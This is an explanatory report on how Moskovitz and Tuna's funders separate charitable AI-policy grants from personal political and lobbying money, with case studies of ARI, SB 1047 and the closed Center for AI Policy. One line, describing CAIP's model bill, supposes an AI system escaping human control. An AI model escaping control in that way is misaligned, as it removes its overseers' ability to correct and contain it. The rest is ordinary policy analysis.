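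## How is the funder kept apart from its donors' personal political giving?

Moskovitz gave $51 million to influence the 2024 US elections, according to *Elon Musk Tops List of 2024 Political Donors*, Meyers's analysis for OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics. He was the ninth-largest donor in the country and the second-largest on the Democratic side, after Michael Bloomberg. Good Ventures Foundation could not legally have given any of that money, because no 501(c)(3) charity, whether a foundation or a public charity, may support or oppose a candidate for public office. A charity that does so can lose its tax exemption.

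This ban is stricter than the rules on lobbying. A foundation can give general support to a public charity that it knows will lobby, but it cannot fund campaigning this way because the charity may not campaign either. A 501(c)(4) organisation also may not spend a foundation's grant on campaigning. Charities can run nonpartisan activities such as voter registration, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *‘Money Is Power’* (2024), though private foundations face extra conditions when they pay for registration drives.

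### Where individuals can give

Individuals can give their own money to any of these recipients, but the gifts are not tax-deductible. They are subject to the limits and disclosure rules that The Chronicle of Philanthropy described for the 2024 elections.

| Recipient | How much may one person give? | What may it do for a candidate? | Is the donor's name public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate's committee | $3,300 per election | Run the campaign | Yes |
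| Party committee | A limited amount | Support the party's candidates | Yes |
| Traditional political action committee (PAC) | A limited amount | Give to the campaign within limits, and spend any amount on its own advertising | Yes |
| Super PAC | Any amount | Spend any amount on its own advertising, but give the campaign nothing | Yes, unless the money comes through a 501(c)(4) organisation |
| 501(c)(4) organisation | Any amount | Campaign, but not as its main activity | Usually not |

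Very large political gifts therefore tend to go to super PACs or 501(c)(4) organisations. Companies and unions can also give unlimited amounts to super PACs.

Ballot measures fall outside the ban on campaigning, because tax law treats support for them as lobbying.

### What Moskovitz and Tuna gave

According to PBS, Moskovitz had made only one federal campaign contribution before 2016, which was $5,200 in 2013 to Sean Eldridge, a Democrat married to another Facebook co-founder. In September 2016 he announced in an essay, "Compelled to Act", that he and Tuna would give $20 million to help defeat Donald Trump. He wrote that they had reservations about anyone using large sums to influence elections, but he considered Trump dangerous and divisive.

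HuffPost reported that two super PACs, For Our Future and the League of Conservation Voters Victory Fund, would each get $5 million. The couple also planned limited gifts to Hillary Clinton's campaign, the Democratic Party and other political groups. Part of the $20 million was for nonpartisan get-out-the-vote groups, which charities can also support.

Moskovitz soon pledged more, though accounts differ on how much. Geidner reported in *Facebook Co-Founder Commits Another $8 Million To Democrats* that $5 million of the new money was for Priorities USA, the main Democratic super PAC. The Forward's *Facebook Co-Founder Dustin Moskovitz Gives $35M to Hillary Clinton and Demcrats* put the additional pledge at $15 million. InfluenceWatch lists $18.5 million in political gifts from Moskovitz that year and $7.9 million from Tuna, a total of $26.4 million. Some of the difference may be money for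 nonpartisan voting groups, which might not appear in campaign filings.

The gifts that InfluenceWatch lists for the couple in 2017 and 2018 total about $7.5 million. Moskovitz gave $3 million to MoveOn.org Political Action and $2 million to the Senate Majority PAC, which supports Democratic candidates for the Senate. Tuna gave about $1.9 million to Real Justice PAC, which works to elect prosecutors who favour criminal justice reform. InfluenceWatch overstated the Action Fund's grants, so its figures here also call for some caution.

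The couple's political giving grew sharply in 2020. Moskovitz gave almost $46 million to Future Forward, a PAC supporting Joe Biden, according to FactCheck.org's *Future Forward USA PAC (FF PAC)* (2022). This was about 30 per cent of the $151 million the PAC raised, and made him its largest individual donor. He also helped shape its advertising strategy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Silicon Valley-backed super PAC to spend $100M on TV ads for Biden*, which drew on reporting by Recode.

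Another $61 million of Future Forward's money came from its parent, a 501(c)(4) organisation that does not have to name its donors. The public record therefore shows only the minimum that any individual gave to support the PAC's work.

By the end of August 2022, neither Moskovitz nor Tuna had given to the Future Forward PAC for that year's elections. FactCheck.org lists three other people as its individual donors by that date.

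For 2024, Wikipedia's article *Dustin Moskovitz* lists $10 million to Future Forward in support of Kamala Harris and $38 million "via Asana". The company itself probably didn't give the $38 million. Campaign finance databases often group gifts by the donor's employer, and the article says almost all of the 2020 contributions listed under Asana came directly from Moskovitz and Tuna.

The gifts described here total roughly $130 million between 2016 and 2024, which is small compared with the more than $5 billion the couple have given through Good Ventures. But they were clearly willing to spend large sums on politics without a tax deduction, so the loss of a deduction can't by itself explain how much or how little they spent on AI legislation.

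### How separate the two kinds of giving are

Moskovitz and Tuna cannot take money back from their foundation and give it to a super PAC, but they can give their own money as they like. They keep that right while sitting on a charity's board, as long as they act for themselves and do not use the charity's money, staff or name.

Grants and political gifts are also decided differently. Staff investigate and recommend grants, but a donor can decide on a political gift alone. Moskovitz's part in Future Forward's advertising suggests that he handled at least some of his political giving himself.

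Gifts to a super PAC are easier to trace than grants from a donor-advised fund, because the super PAC has to report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

It is much less clear whether the funder's staff advise on political gifts. Tuna's 2017 and 2018 gifts to Real Justice PAC are the kind of political contribution Karnofsky had said the company might recommend, but that doesn't show that staff recommended them. Open Philanthropy's later account of its governance describes advice on grants and investments but does not mention political gifts.

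Such advice would be legal if it came from the company's employees, because the company is not a charity and Moskovitz and Tuna cover the funder's operating costs. It would be a problem if the research nonprofit's employees gave it during paid working hours, because a charity would then be using its resources for a campaign.

The funder also spends money on elections through one of its own entities. The Action Fund spent $1.2 million in 2024, far less than Moskovitz's $51 million.

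Moskovitz and Tuna also sit on the funder's boards, so a politician who benefits from one of Moskovitz's super PAC gifts and then hears from a think tank that Good Ventures supports could reasonably connect the two. Separate accounts satisfy the tax rules, but the political gifts can still affect how officials see the grants.

### The AI election money of 2026

Two networks of political committees led the fight over AI in the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and national AI rules that would override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards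 and has major backing from Anthropic.

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate races, by a count that Stan cites. The biggest fight was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote a state AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

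Groups can announce far more money than they have spent on elections. In April, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million. But by mid-October the super PACs had spent $28.4 million and had a little over $20 million left, according to Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026).

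Some of the difference may have gone to Build American AI, the network's nonprofit arm. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported that the group planned to spend at least $10 million on AI policy ads.

*AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI safety groups and individual donors spent $48 million on candidates. The donors included employees of AI companies and research groups, such as Aryan Bhatt of Redwood Research, which is one of Coefficient Giving's largest AI grantees. Bhatt's political gifts do not turn the grant to Redwood into election spending, because an employee's salary is the employee's own money. The law would treat the gifts differently only if the employer had directed or reimbursed them.

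Curi mentions Coefficient Giving as a long-standing funder of AI safety groups but does not name Moskovitz or Tuna among the political donors. Her article is not a full list, so they may still have given to an AI-related committee in this cycle. Direct gifts to the super PACs would appear in the PACs' FEC reports, but a gift to a 501(c)(4) organisation might never become public.

### Anthropic's gifts to Public First

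Anthropic gave Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) organisation in the Public First network, $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

Anthropic (2026) said in July that both gifts were only for public education and policy work, and that Public First Action could not use them to influence any candidate's election. The company's February announcement had not mentioned this restriction. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the first gift as money for a group backing congressional candidates.

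Both descriptions can be accurate, because a gift for policy work can free up the group's other money for elections, just as a foundation's grant for research can free up a 501(c)(4) organisation's money for lobbying.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC in the Public First network, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026). Moskovitz similarly separates his personal giving from his institutional giving, but the law requires much more of that separation in his case. Anthropic chose to keep the $40 million out of candidate elections; it could have given the money to a super PAC, which Good Ventures could not legally have done.

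The table compares Anthropic's gifts with two grants that the funder could in principle recommend to Public First Action, and with a personal gift to a super PAC.

| Source of the money | May it pay for lobbying on an AI bill? | May it help to elect a candidate? |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures Foundation | No, by law | No, by law |
| Action Fund | Yes | Yes, if campaigning is not the Action Fund's main activity |
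| Anthropic | Yes, as part of Public First Action's policy work | No, by Anthropic's choice |
| Personal gift to a super PAC | Possibly, but super PACs exist mainly to influence elections | Yes |

A Good Ventures grant to Public First Action could pay for research or nonpartisan public education if Good Ventures exercised expenditure responsibility. Money for a campaign supporting a particular AI bill would have to come from the Action Fund, which could legally offer Public First Action money on the same terms as Anthropic did.

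## Which AI policy work did the grants pay for?

The Action Fund has paid for AI lobbying at least once. In 2024 it committed $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a 501(c)(4) organisation in Washington that spent more than half its budget that year on advocacy and lobbying. But most of the AI policy money in the public record went to charities, mainly think tanks and training programmes.

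### The larger grants

The table sorts some of the larger US grants by the recipient's legal form and the grant's purpose. The amounts for Georgetown, Horizon and RAND come from Grantable, a grant-search site that draws on tax returns, and cover grants Good Ventures Foundation made in 2023. Several of the other amounts were pledged over two years, so adding up the column would give a misleading total.

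| Purpose and legal form | Recipient | Amount and year | Payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research at a university | Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | $17.9m (2023) | Good Ventures Foundation |
| Research and advocacy by a charity | Foundation for American Innovation | $0.6m (2023), $0.4m (2024) | Probably Good Ventures |
| Policy work by a charity | Federation of American Scientists | $0.4m (2023) | Action Fund |
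| General support for a training charity | Horizon Institute for Public Service | $11.8m (2023) | Good Ventures Foundation |
| General support for a charity | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $11.5m (2025) | Not public |
| General support for a charity | RAND Corporation | $10.5m (2023) | Good Ventures Foundation |
| General support for a charity | Center for Responsible Innovation | $3.0m (2024) | Not public |
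| General support for a 501(c)(4) | ARI | $3.0m (2024) | Action Fund |
| Policy work by a 501(c)(4) | IFP Action | $1.2m and $0.3m (2023) | Action Fund |

The figure for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, comes from Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*, which copies Open Philanthropy's entry. Open Philanthropy also paid for similar work abroad. It lists $5.4 million for an AI governance programme at the University of Oxford, and it recommended $636,000 for the Tony Blair Institute to publish papers, hold roundtables and prepare policy briefings.

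Good Ventures Foundation's three grants in the table total $40.2 million. The Action Fund's larger grants for AI work in the same year total about $1.4 million, or $2.6 million with IFP Action's broader grant. The comparison is rough because RAND in particular does a lot of work outside AI.

The Action Fund also pays for work other than lobbying. Its 2024 return, as reproduced by Kindora, lists 29 US grants. Seven were plainly for AI work and totalled $3.8 million. ARI received over three-quarters of that, and the rest funded work including a cybersecurity bootcamp, competition prizes and research on AI policy in the EU and Latin America.

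The fund also gave $400,000 to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group. The amount matches one of two general support grants that Open Philanthropy published for GovAI around the same time; the other was for $600,000. The funder may have wanted GovAI to have some money free of the restrictions on charitable funds, but it published no explanation.

### The request for proposals

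The best public guide to what the funder wanted is Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* on AI governance, which was open by October 2024. It invited work in six areas:

- technical AI governance, such as tests of models and security standards for AI developers
- policy development, meaning government proposals detailed enough for policymakers to debate and carry out
- policies that leading AI companies could adopt voluntarily or under legal requirements
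- international AI governance
- law, including liability, antitrust and the drafting of AI policies
- strategic analysis, such as forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive and how it might cause harm.

The descriptions of the first five areas all begin with "developing and vetting", and none of the six areas is about persuading legislators to adopt the results. The funder said it would consider exceptional proposals outside these areas, so the call did not rule out lobbying groups. However, its examples include workshops, a database of AI incidents and a website that tracks legislation, but no campaign for a bill.

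Good Ventures Foundation could pay for nearly all of this work without funding lobbying as tax law defines it. Legal drafting comes closest to lobbying, because a group that sends a legislator the text of a bill without being asked is lobbying.

Applicants could propose a research project, a training programme, some other defined project, or general support for an existing organisation. Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for general support because it considered unrestricted grants broader and harder to assess. It expected these applicants to plan work close to what they had already done well, and it discouraged proposals for new organisations with broad aims. In October 2024 it raised the bar for every kind of application because it had received more than its staff could handle.

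These preferences probably hurt lobbying groups more than research groups, whatever the intention. Researchers can plan a report a year ahead, but lobbyists have to respond when a committee schedules a vote or someone rewrites the bill, which is much easier with unrestricted money. Most groups lobbying on AI were also young, so they had little past work to point to.

A footnote to the call states that the funder could give general support only to 501(c)(3) organisations, their foreign equivalents and 501(c)(4) organisations. Good Ventures Foundation cannot lawfully give general support to a 501(c)(4) organisation, so the funder must have had another payer in mind. The call did not mention the Action Fund, but it named Good Ventures and "more than 20" other philanthropists, who together would probably give over $50 million to the field in 2024. Any of them who gave their own money could also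 have paid for lobbying.

In the same footnote, "organization" included university departments and projects under a fiscal sponsor. For tax purposes, a grant to either would be a project grant, whatever the funder called it.

Coefficient Giving's later *Request for Proposals* kept the six areas and the stricter standard for general support. It added that the funder is nonpartisan, regards AI governance as a bipartisan issue and welcomes proposals from across the political spectrum. The call closed on 25 January 2026. Coefficient Giving said it would put more staff time into finding gaps and filling them itself, so the published criteria are now a less reliable guide to what it will fund.

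Neither version mentions lobbying or earmarking. Open Philanthropy told applicants only that its awards depended on legal checks and that law or policy might limit them. No grant agreement between the funder and an AI policy group appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether Good Ventures' general support grants let these charities lobby with the money, as the law would allow, or forbid it, as many foundations do.

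### Americans for Responsible Innovation and its sister charity

Open Philanthropy recommended two general support grants, each of $3 million over two years. One was for ARI, which it described as a nonprofit advocacy organisation focused on AI. The other was for the Center for Responsible Innovation (CRI), a charity that works on policy research, education and what Open Philanthropy called "issue promotion". Neither grant entry lists the payer.

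The Action Fund gave ARI $2,948,728 in general support, according to Grantable's listing of the fund's 2024 tax return. CRI does not appear among the fund's US grants that year, so CRI's money probably came from Good Ventures Foundation or another charitable source.

The Action Fund's accounting almost certainly explains why the ARI figure falls $51,272 short of $3 million. The fund seems to record money it will pay later at slightly less than its face value, then add the difference the following year. In 2023 it recorded $2,977,361 for the housing group California YIMBY and $1,966,904 for Open New York. In 2024 it recorded another $22,639 and $33,096 for them, bringing the totals to exactly $3 million and $2 million.

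Open Philanthropy does not appear to have altered ARI's public entry, at least up to November 2025, when the funder changed its name. Its grant list that month still showed the same recipient, amount and purpose.

ARI was a very new organisation for a grant of this kind. According to Cause IQ's *Americans for Responsible Innovation*, it had no employees in 2023 and spent $23,064. Despite the higher bar for general support, the funder was evidently willing to back an advocacy group with almost no record. Its leaders did have one, as its president, Brad Carson, is a former congressman.

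ARI's 2024 return, in Siviq's data, shows how it spent $2.6 million that year:

| Activity | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Advocacy and lobbying | $1.36m | 53% |
| Policy research and analysis | $0.54m | 21% |
| Communications and coalitions | $0.18m | 7% |
| Management and fundraising | $0.51m | 20% |

The first line includes $467,500 for two outside lobbying firms. It also includes work to influence the executive branch, some of which does not count as lobbying under tax law. ARI reported no election activity.

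The Action Fund's grant may not have paid for any of this. At the end of 2024, donors had promised ARI $3.1 million that they had not yet paid. ARI does not name those donors, but the amount is close enough to the grant's $3 million to suggest that it included the whole grant. If so, ARI paid its 2024 lobbyists with money from other donors, and the grant went toward policy work in 2025 and 2026. Even if the fund had already paid half the grant, ARI raised at least $2.2 million from other sources that year.

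Splitting the money between two organisations greatly increased the amount of lobbying it could fund. If CRI had made the 501(h) election and had no funding beyond its half, $1.5 million a year, it could have spent $225,000 a year on lobbying. ARI could spend all of its $1.5million, for a total of $1,725,000. If the funder had instead given the full $3 million a year to CRI, the limit would have been $300,000. Using the Action Fund for half the money therefore raised the limit almost sixfold, and a funder whose only aim was to avoid lobbying would probably not have arranged the grants that way.

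ARI and the charity CRI have to keep their money separate. ARI owed CRI $110,283 at the end of 2024, probably because CRI had first paid some of their shared costs. If ARI never repaid such costs, CRI would in effect be paying for some of ARI's lobbying.

CRI also does advocacy. Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* describes its own support for CRI as funding work "to advocate for responsible AI development" through policy research and coalition-building.

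### The Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress

In June 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended $552,500 to the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank, for "policy research and advocacy intended to improve AI safety". A second grant of $423,500 followed for the same purpose. Open Philanthropy called it an "exit grant", a last payment that gives a group time to find other funders, and did not say why it was ending its support.

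Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation — Exit Grant* dates the second award to July 2024, and Good Ventures also lists the first award on its website. Good Ventures Foundation is therefore the most likely payer, although a website listing is weaker evidence than a tax return.

Much advocacy is not lobbying, so the wording is not evidence of a violation. The exit grant is harder to classify because the funder described it both as support for a particular line of work and as "operational support". The difference matters legally because the budget formula applies only to project grants.

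The word "advocate" also appears in grants beyond AI. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $2.32 million to Global Shield, which advocates policies to reduce global catastrophic risks in general.

In 2023 the Action Fund made two grants to IFP Action, the sister organisation of the Institute for Progress, the think tank that Caleb Watney co-founded. It gave $1.2 million for "development and research on various public policies" and $341,660 for "AI policy". Cause IQ lists IFP Action's annual revenue as $1,541,660, exactly the sum of the two grants, so the Action Fund seems to have supplied all of its income for that year.

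The grants' stated purposes sound like think tank work, and Good Ventures could have paid for much the same research at the institute. Paying through the Action Fund left IFP Action free to lobby for its proposals, though the stated purposes don't show how much lobbying it did. Only about 22 per cent of the money was specifically for AI.

### SB 1047

California's SB 1047 is a useful test of how much Open Philanthropy's money went to work on a specific bill. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write and follow safety plans, and let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month.

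In California, a bill's "sponsors" are outside groups that help to write it or organise support for it. SB 1047's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth organisation. Open Philanthropy's clearest link is to the Action Fund, because it had recommended roughly $9 million in general support for the fund's sister charity, the Center for AI Safety, in 2022 and 2023.

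None of the three sponsors appears among the Open Philanthropy Action Fund's US grants for 2024 or its 2023 grants of about $200,000 or more. The Action Fund was the obvious entity to use if Open Philanthropy had wanted to pay directly for the campaign, so this absence is some evidence that it did not. A sponsor could still have received a smaller grant in 2023, or money through another organisation.

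The general support for the Center for AI Safety could still have helped SB 1047. The charity could lobby within its own limit, and years of funding had paid for staff and research that made its views more influential in Sacramento. But any charitable money it passed to its sister organisation for lobbying would have counted as the charity's own lobbying. On this evidence, the funder helped to build one of the organisations behind the bill. Outsiders cannot tell who paid for most of the lobbying, because lobbying records do not list the donors behind a group that hires lobbyists.

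ARI is an unlikely source of hidden support for the bill, because it said its lobbying programme targeted Congress and the federal executive branch, and most or all of the Action Fund's grant probably arrived after the veto.

### The bills of 2025 and 2026

ARI's grant was running during the largest AI dispute in Congress in 2025, over a proposal to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. According to Longterm Wiki, ARI helped organise a letter from 260 state legislators, including 130 Republicans and 129 Democrats, opposing the ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from that year's budget bill.

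ARI could legally spend the Action Fund's money on this fight. But the grant was for general support, so ARI did not have to match particular dollars to particular campaigns, and its donors may not know whether the money went to this one. This is still the best-documented case of the funder supporting a group while that group fought over federal AI legislation.

There is less evidence on California's next AI safety bill, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans. Newsom signed it in September 2025. Its sponsors were Encode, Economic Security California Action and a newer group, the Secure AI Project. The latest Action Fund return on ProPublica covers 2024, so it doesn't show whether the fund backed any of these groups during the campaign.

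ARI was still lobbying in 2026. A U.S. Senate record from July lists it as its own client, which means its own staff lobby. Longterm Wiki puts its lobbying spending at $2.1 million but does not give the period. If that covers one year, it exceeds the $1.5 million a year that the Action Fund promised, and other donors must be paying for a substantial part of it.

The two-year grant should run out around the end of 2026. The Action Fund's tax return for that year is not due until May 2027, or November with an extension. Unless the funder announces a renewal, outsiders may not learn of one until months into the next Congress.

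## Why did the funder hold back from direct legislative advocacy?

Open Philanthropy's grant to ARI shows that it could fund AI lobbying and was sometimes willing to. But in early 2025 it turned down a smaller lobbying group, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which closed within months. Open Philanthropy staff told CAIP that money for 501(c)(4) organisations was scarce and that CAIP's record was not strong enough to get any of it.

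Tax law only partly explains that scarcity, because Moskovitz and Tuna could have put more money into the Action Fund. Their willingness to fund such work and their advisers' worries about clumsy lobbying probably mattered more.

### The Center for AI Policy

CAIP was a 501(c)(4) organisation that openly asked Congress for binding AI safety laws. Four volunteers with no political experience launched it in June 2023. By January 2025 it had a team of ten, including several people with long careers in Washington.

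Its most ambitious product was a model bill, the Responsible AI Act, which it published in April 2024 and rewrote a year later to appeal to Republicans. Jason Green-Lowe, CAIP's executive director, described the main provisions. The bill would have:

- made developers of the most advanced models pass private safety audits, and let a small new government office block a release if it thought an audit inadequate
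- made developers share liability for catastrophes with the businesses and users who helped cause them
- imposed security rules on the largest data centres, and made wholesalers report large sales of AI chips
- given the government emergency powers over an AI system that was causing a catastrophe or escaping human control.

This was, in effect, a licensing scheme. Green-Lowe thought it was the strongest proposal Congress would listen to, since talk of banning superintelligence tended to draw blank stares and end meetings quickly.

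CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years. Green-Lowe said three offices accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills, but he would not name them, so outsiders can't check how much the edits mattered. None of the three bills passed, though that Congress passed very little legislation. CAIP also endorsed about a dozen bills and was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have provided $5 million for ways for laboratories to check who was buying synthetic DNA.

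In 2024, several donors gave the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) six-figure sums after a half-hour video call. The next year, its funding fell by more than half. CAIP needed about $1.6 million a year, and Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and the Long-Term Future Fund all declined to fund it.

The Center for AI Policy stopped most of its work in June 2025 and laid off most of its staff. It kept a small reserve for confidential reviews of federal bills and for its volunteer network. Restarting would require at least six months of funding upfront at about $150,000 a month, or $900,000.

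CAIP caused some of its own problems. Tristan Williams, a former research fellow there, wrote after it closed that it had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Staff disagreed about how to pursue the mission, and two founding members left early. Thomas Larsen, a co-founder, left in the spring of 2024. According to Green-Lowe, Larsen had found political change harder than he expected and doubted that CAIP could succeed before superintelligence arrived. Green-Lowe believes funders gave Larsen's departure far too much weight.

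Did CAIP make a difference? Williams's answer was that nobody really knows.

### What Open Philanthropy told CAIP

In the rejection email, which Green-Lowe published, Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's policy thinking and said its lobbying record was better than staff had first thought. But staff still doubted CAIP's political skill. They thought it was good at refining policy ideas and educating policymakers, which an ordinary charity could do. They also had an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) advocacy groups because "heightened sensitivities" and worse tax treatment made donors' money scarce.

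The remark about ordinary charities is fair, because if CAIP was better at educating people than at lobbying them, a funder could get much the same work by giving tax-deductible money to a charity.

Green-Lowe objected that the email contained no scores, benchmarks, or explanation of how high the bar was. Open Philanthropy had published criteria for AI governance grants, such as track record and cost-effectiveness, but the email did not go through them one by one. Green-Lowe had helped run grant competitions for homelessness services, where judges scored each application against a written list. He wanted AI funders to do the same but remain free to overrule the scores. One grantmaker replied that lobbying groups would game such a system, for instance by holding hundreds of pointless meetings with junior staff.

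This complaint gives good reason to think the decision was opaque, but it doesn't show that the decision was wrong. A commenter on CAIP's public appeal for funding argued that outsiders should be wary of a group that every major funder has turned down, because funders often know damaging things that they have good reason not to publish.

That argument would be stronger if the funders had judged CAIP independently. Some told Green-Lowe they had heard from third parties that CAIP was not a good use of money. An adviser to another funder admitted that they mainly deferred to people in Washington. A few well-connected sceptics could therefore have influenced several decisions.

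At least one donor said it tried to estimate how much good a group's bills would do and how close they had come to passing. Green-Lowe replied that CAIP's bills were less likely to pass than other groups' but would do much more good. Suppose one group raises a modest bill's chance of passing by five percentage points, and a licensing law would do fifty times as much good as that bill. A second group would do as much good by raising the licensing law's chance by a tenth of a percentage point. Nobody can measure a change that small, so a funder has to rely on its opinion of the people doing the lobbying.

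### Did the law stand in the way?

Good Ventures Foundation could not lawfully have given CAIP general support, but the Action Fund could have. CAIP's annual budget was less than 3 per cent of what the Action Fund spent in 2024.

Moskovitz and Tuna cannot deduct what they give to the Action Fund, but they decide how much to give, so a shortage of 501(c)(4) money is partly their own choice. Moskovitz's election spending in 2024 suggests that the lost deduction was not the main obstacle.

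The law and sponsors' rules probably hurt CAIP more when it looked for money elsewhere. Williams estimated that about 38 per cent of US giving passes through foundations, donor-advised funds and company matching schemes, which often can't fund 501(c)(4) organisations. Large donors with their own 501(c)(4) funds could get around these limits in a way that most of CAIP's other potential supporters couldn't.

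### Uncertainty about what to ask for

In late 2024 Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team, published a list of corrections to what he saw as misconceptions about the funder. He wrote that its AI teams "spend almost no time directly advocating for specific policy ideas", which describes how staff spend their own time. He also wrote that most of the grant money had gone to developing talent and producing basic knowledge rather than to advocacy for particular measures.

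He explained this by saying that the team did not know how large the risks from AI were, which were most worrying, when the worst might arrive or what would prevent them. It therefore paid a wide range of groups, some of which wanted nearly opposite things, to develop, debate and advocate for policies.

This is a sensible hedge for a funder that can't tell which law would work, but a weaker reason for doing so little lobbying. Muehlhauser wrote in the same post that the leading AI companies' safety precautions were inadequate and that they needed substantial regulation, so he was fairly sure of the general direction. Some of CAIP's priorities for 2025, such as protection for whistleblowers at AI companies and better cybersecurity, also look useful on almost any view of the risk.

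How long a funder can wait before backing legislation depends on how soon it expects very powerful AI. Williams complained that many funders acted as if such AI were decades away. If it might arrive within five years, they would have to back some laws before the research was complete.

Green-Lowe thought the research was already good enough. He listed eleven policies that researchers had proposed, often years earlier, but that nobody had drafted in detail or presented to decision-makers. He estimated that a typical congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, so good ideas don't reach Congress unless someone brings them to staffers' attention.

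Green-Lowe's case that the field needed more lobbyists depends on most of those eleven policies working roughly as intended. If they would fail once companies started looking for loopholes, the field needed people to fix them first. He would probably answer that drafting the actual bill exposes those problems, and CAIP's drafting was one of the things Open Philanthropy admired.

### Fear of doing harm

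In December 2023, a year before Muehlhauser's post, another member of the team, Trevor Levin, answered the charge that Open Philanthropy was too wary of lobbying and campaigns. Replying to a reader of his post *EU policymakers reach an agreement on the AI Act*, Levin said he thought the funder's strategy was "pretty bullish" on communications and advocacy, but that it had taken a while to get enough staff to understand the opportunities. He mentioned its support for advocacy by the Institute for Progress and by the policy analyst Sam Hammond.

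Levin stressed that he was giving personal opinions, and most of them concerned the quality of advocacy. He was keen for people with long experience of Congress to meet its staff, and for talented writers to start blogs. He was "very, very nervous" about winning quick victories with bad arguments. He wanted AI safety to stay bipartisan and avoid making needless enemies. He wrote that some of the most useful advocacy looks a lot like research, because it explains a difficult idea clearly enough for outsiders to criticise it or take it up.

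He also thought CAIP was doing good work, though it had a short record. But he personally liked much more advocacy than he thought Open Philanthropy should fund. The funder had a higher standard, and it was the wrong source of money for some projects.

There is a case for holding lobbying grants to a stricter standard than research grants. A poor research grant usually wastes only money, while poor lobbying can make an issue partisan or help pass a bad law, and Williams noted that Congress rarely repeals laws outright. He wanted much more lobbying, but he accepted that these risks justified extra care in choosing whom to fund.

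He disagreed about how much. He argued that a bill can contain an expiry date, which limits the damage if it turns out badly, that CAIP sought support from both parties, and that AI was going to become a political issue whether or not safety groups took part. The super PAC money of 2026 supports his last point, but it doesn't show that more lobbying in 2024 would have been harmless.

Funders also worried that a weak group could use up attention that a better one needed. Williams thought the opposite was more likely. Representative Bill Foster attended an event where student groups that CAIP had brought to Washington demonstrated the dangers of AI, and he later went to other AI safety events, though a single case is weak evidence for either view.

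Bad publicity may have been another worry. Someone who worked in government relations commented on Green-Lowe's appeal that there had been an effective effort to tie AI safety groups to their funders, and pointed to Politico's coverage. This raised the risk for any prominent donor who supported federal policy work. The commenter did not know whether it had influenced CAIP's funders. Such a worry would fit the "heightened sensitivities" in the rejection email, but Open Philanthropy did not explain that phrase.

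### Three researchers for every advocate

Green-Lowe tried to measure the imbalance between researchers and advocates in US AI governance by going through organisations' websites and LinkedIn. He counted 202.5 full-time equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates, a ratio of about 3.6 to 1.

He classified people mainly by job title, so a "policy analyst" counted as a researcher and a "government relations associate" as an advocate. He divided managers and support staff by what their organisations did. He left out technical safety researchers, government employees, most professors and people who worked on recruitment or training.

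He left out CAIP's own team of ten because he expected them all to lose their jobs. Counting them as advocates would have lowered the ratio to about 3.1. He also left out Epoch AI's 22 staff, and counting them as researchers would have raised it to about 4.

Green-Lowe assumed that researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and are half as effective at it per hour as full-time advocates, which brings the ratio to a little under 3 to 1. He did not publish the list of names, so these judgements are hard to check, though he offered to show it to people with a specific concern.

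The count covers people across the whole field, so it doesn't measure what Open Philanthropy funded. It also can't show what the right ratio would be, a question Green-Lowe addressed with an analogy to building houses. One surveyor can save a crew of 1,000 builders a great deal of time, but a crew of two would be foolish to make one of them a full-time surveyor. He argued that research is like surveying because it helps only by making advocates more effective.

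The analogy works for research meant to support a bill, but less well for a test of dangerous capabilities that a company adopts voluntarily or an analysis that an agency uses to write an export rule, because neither requires anyone to lobby Congress. Green-Lowe discounted these routes because he thought only Congress could both overrule AI companies and make its decisions last. Someone who expects agencies or companies to matter more could reasonably disagree with his conclusion even if they accept his count.

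### Too few staff, or the wrong ones?

Green-Lowe attributed the imbalance to researchers choosing the grants. He looked up the careers of AI safety grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and found only one who was definitely an expert in political advocacy.

Another five were borderline, so he counted each as half an advocacy expert and half a researcher. Ten more had minor political experience, and he counted each as 15 per cent of an advocacy expert. The total was equivalent to 5 advocacy experts and 19 researchers, or nearly four researchers per expert.

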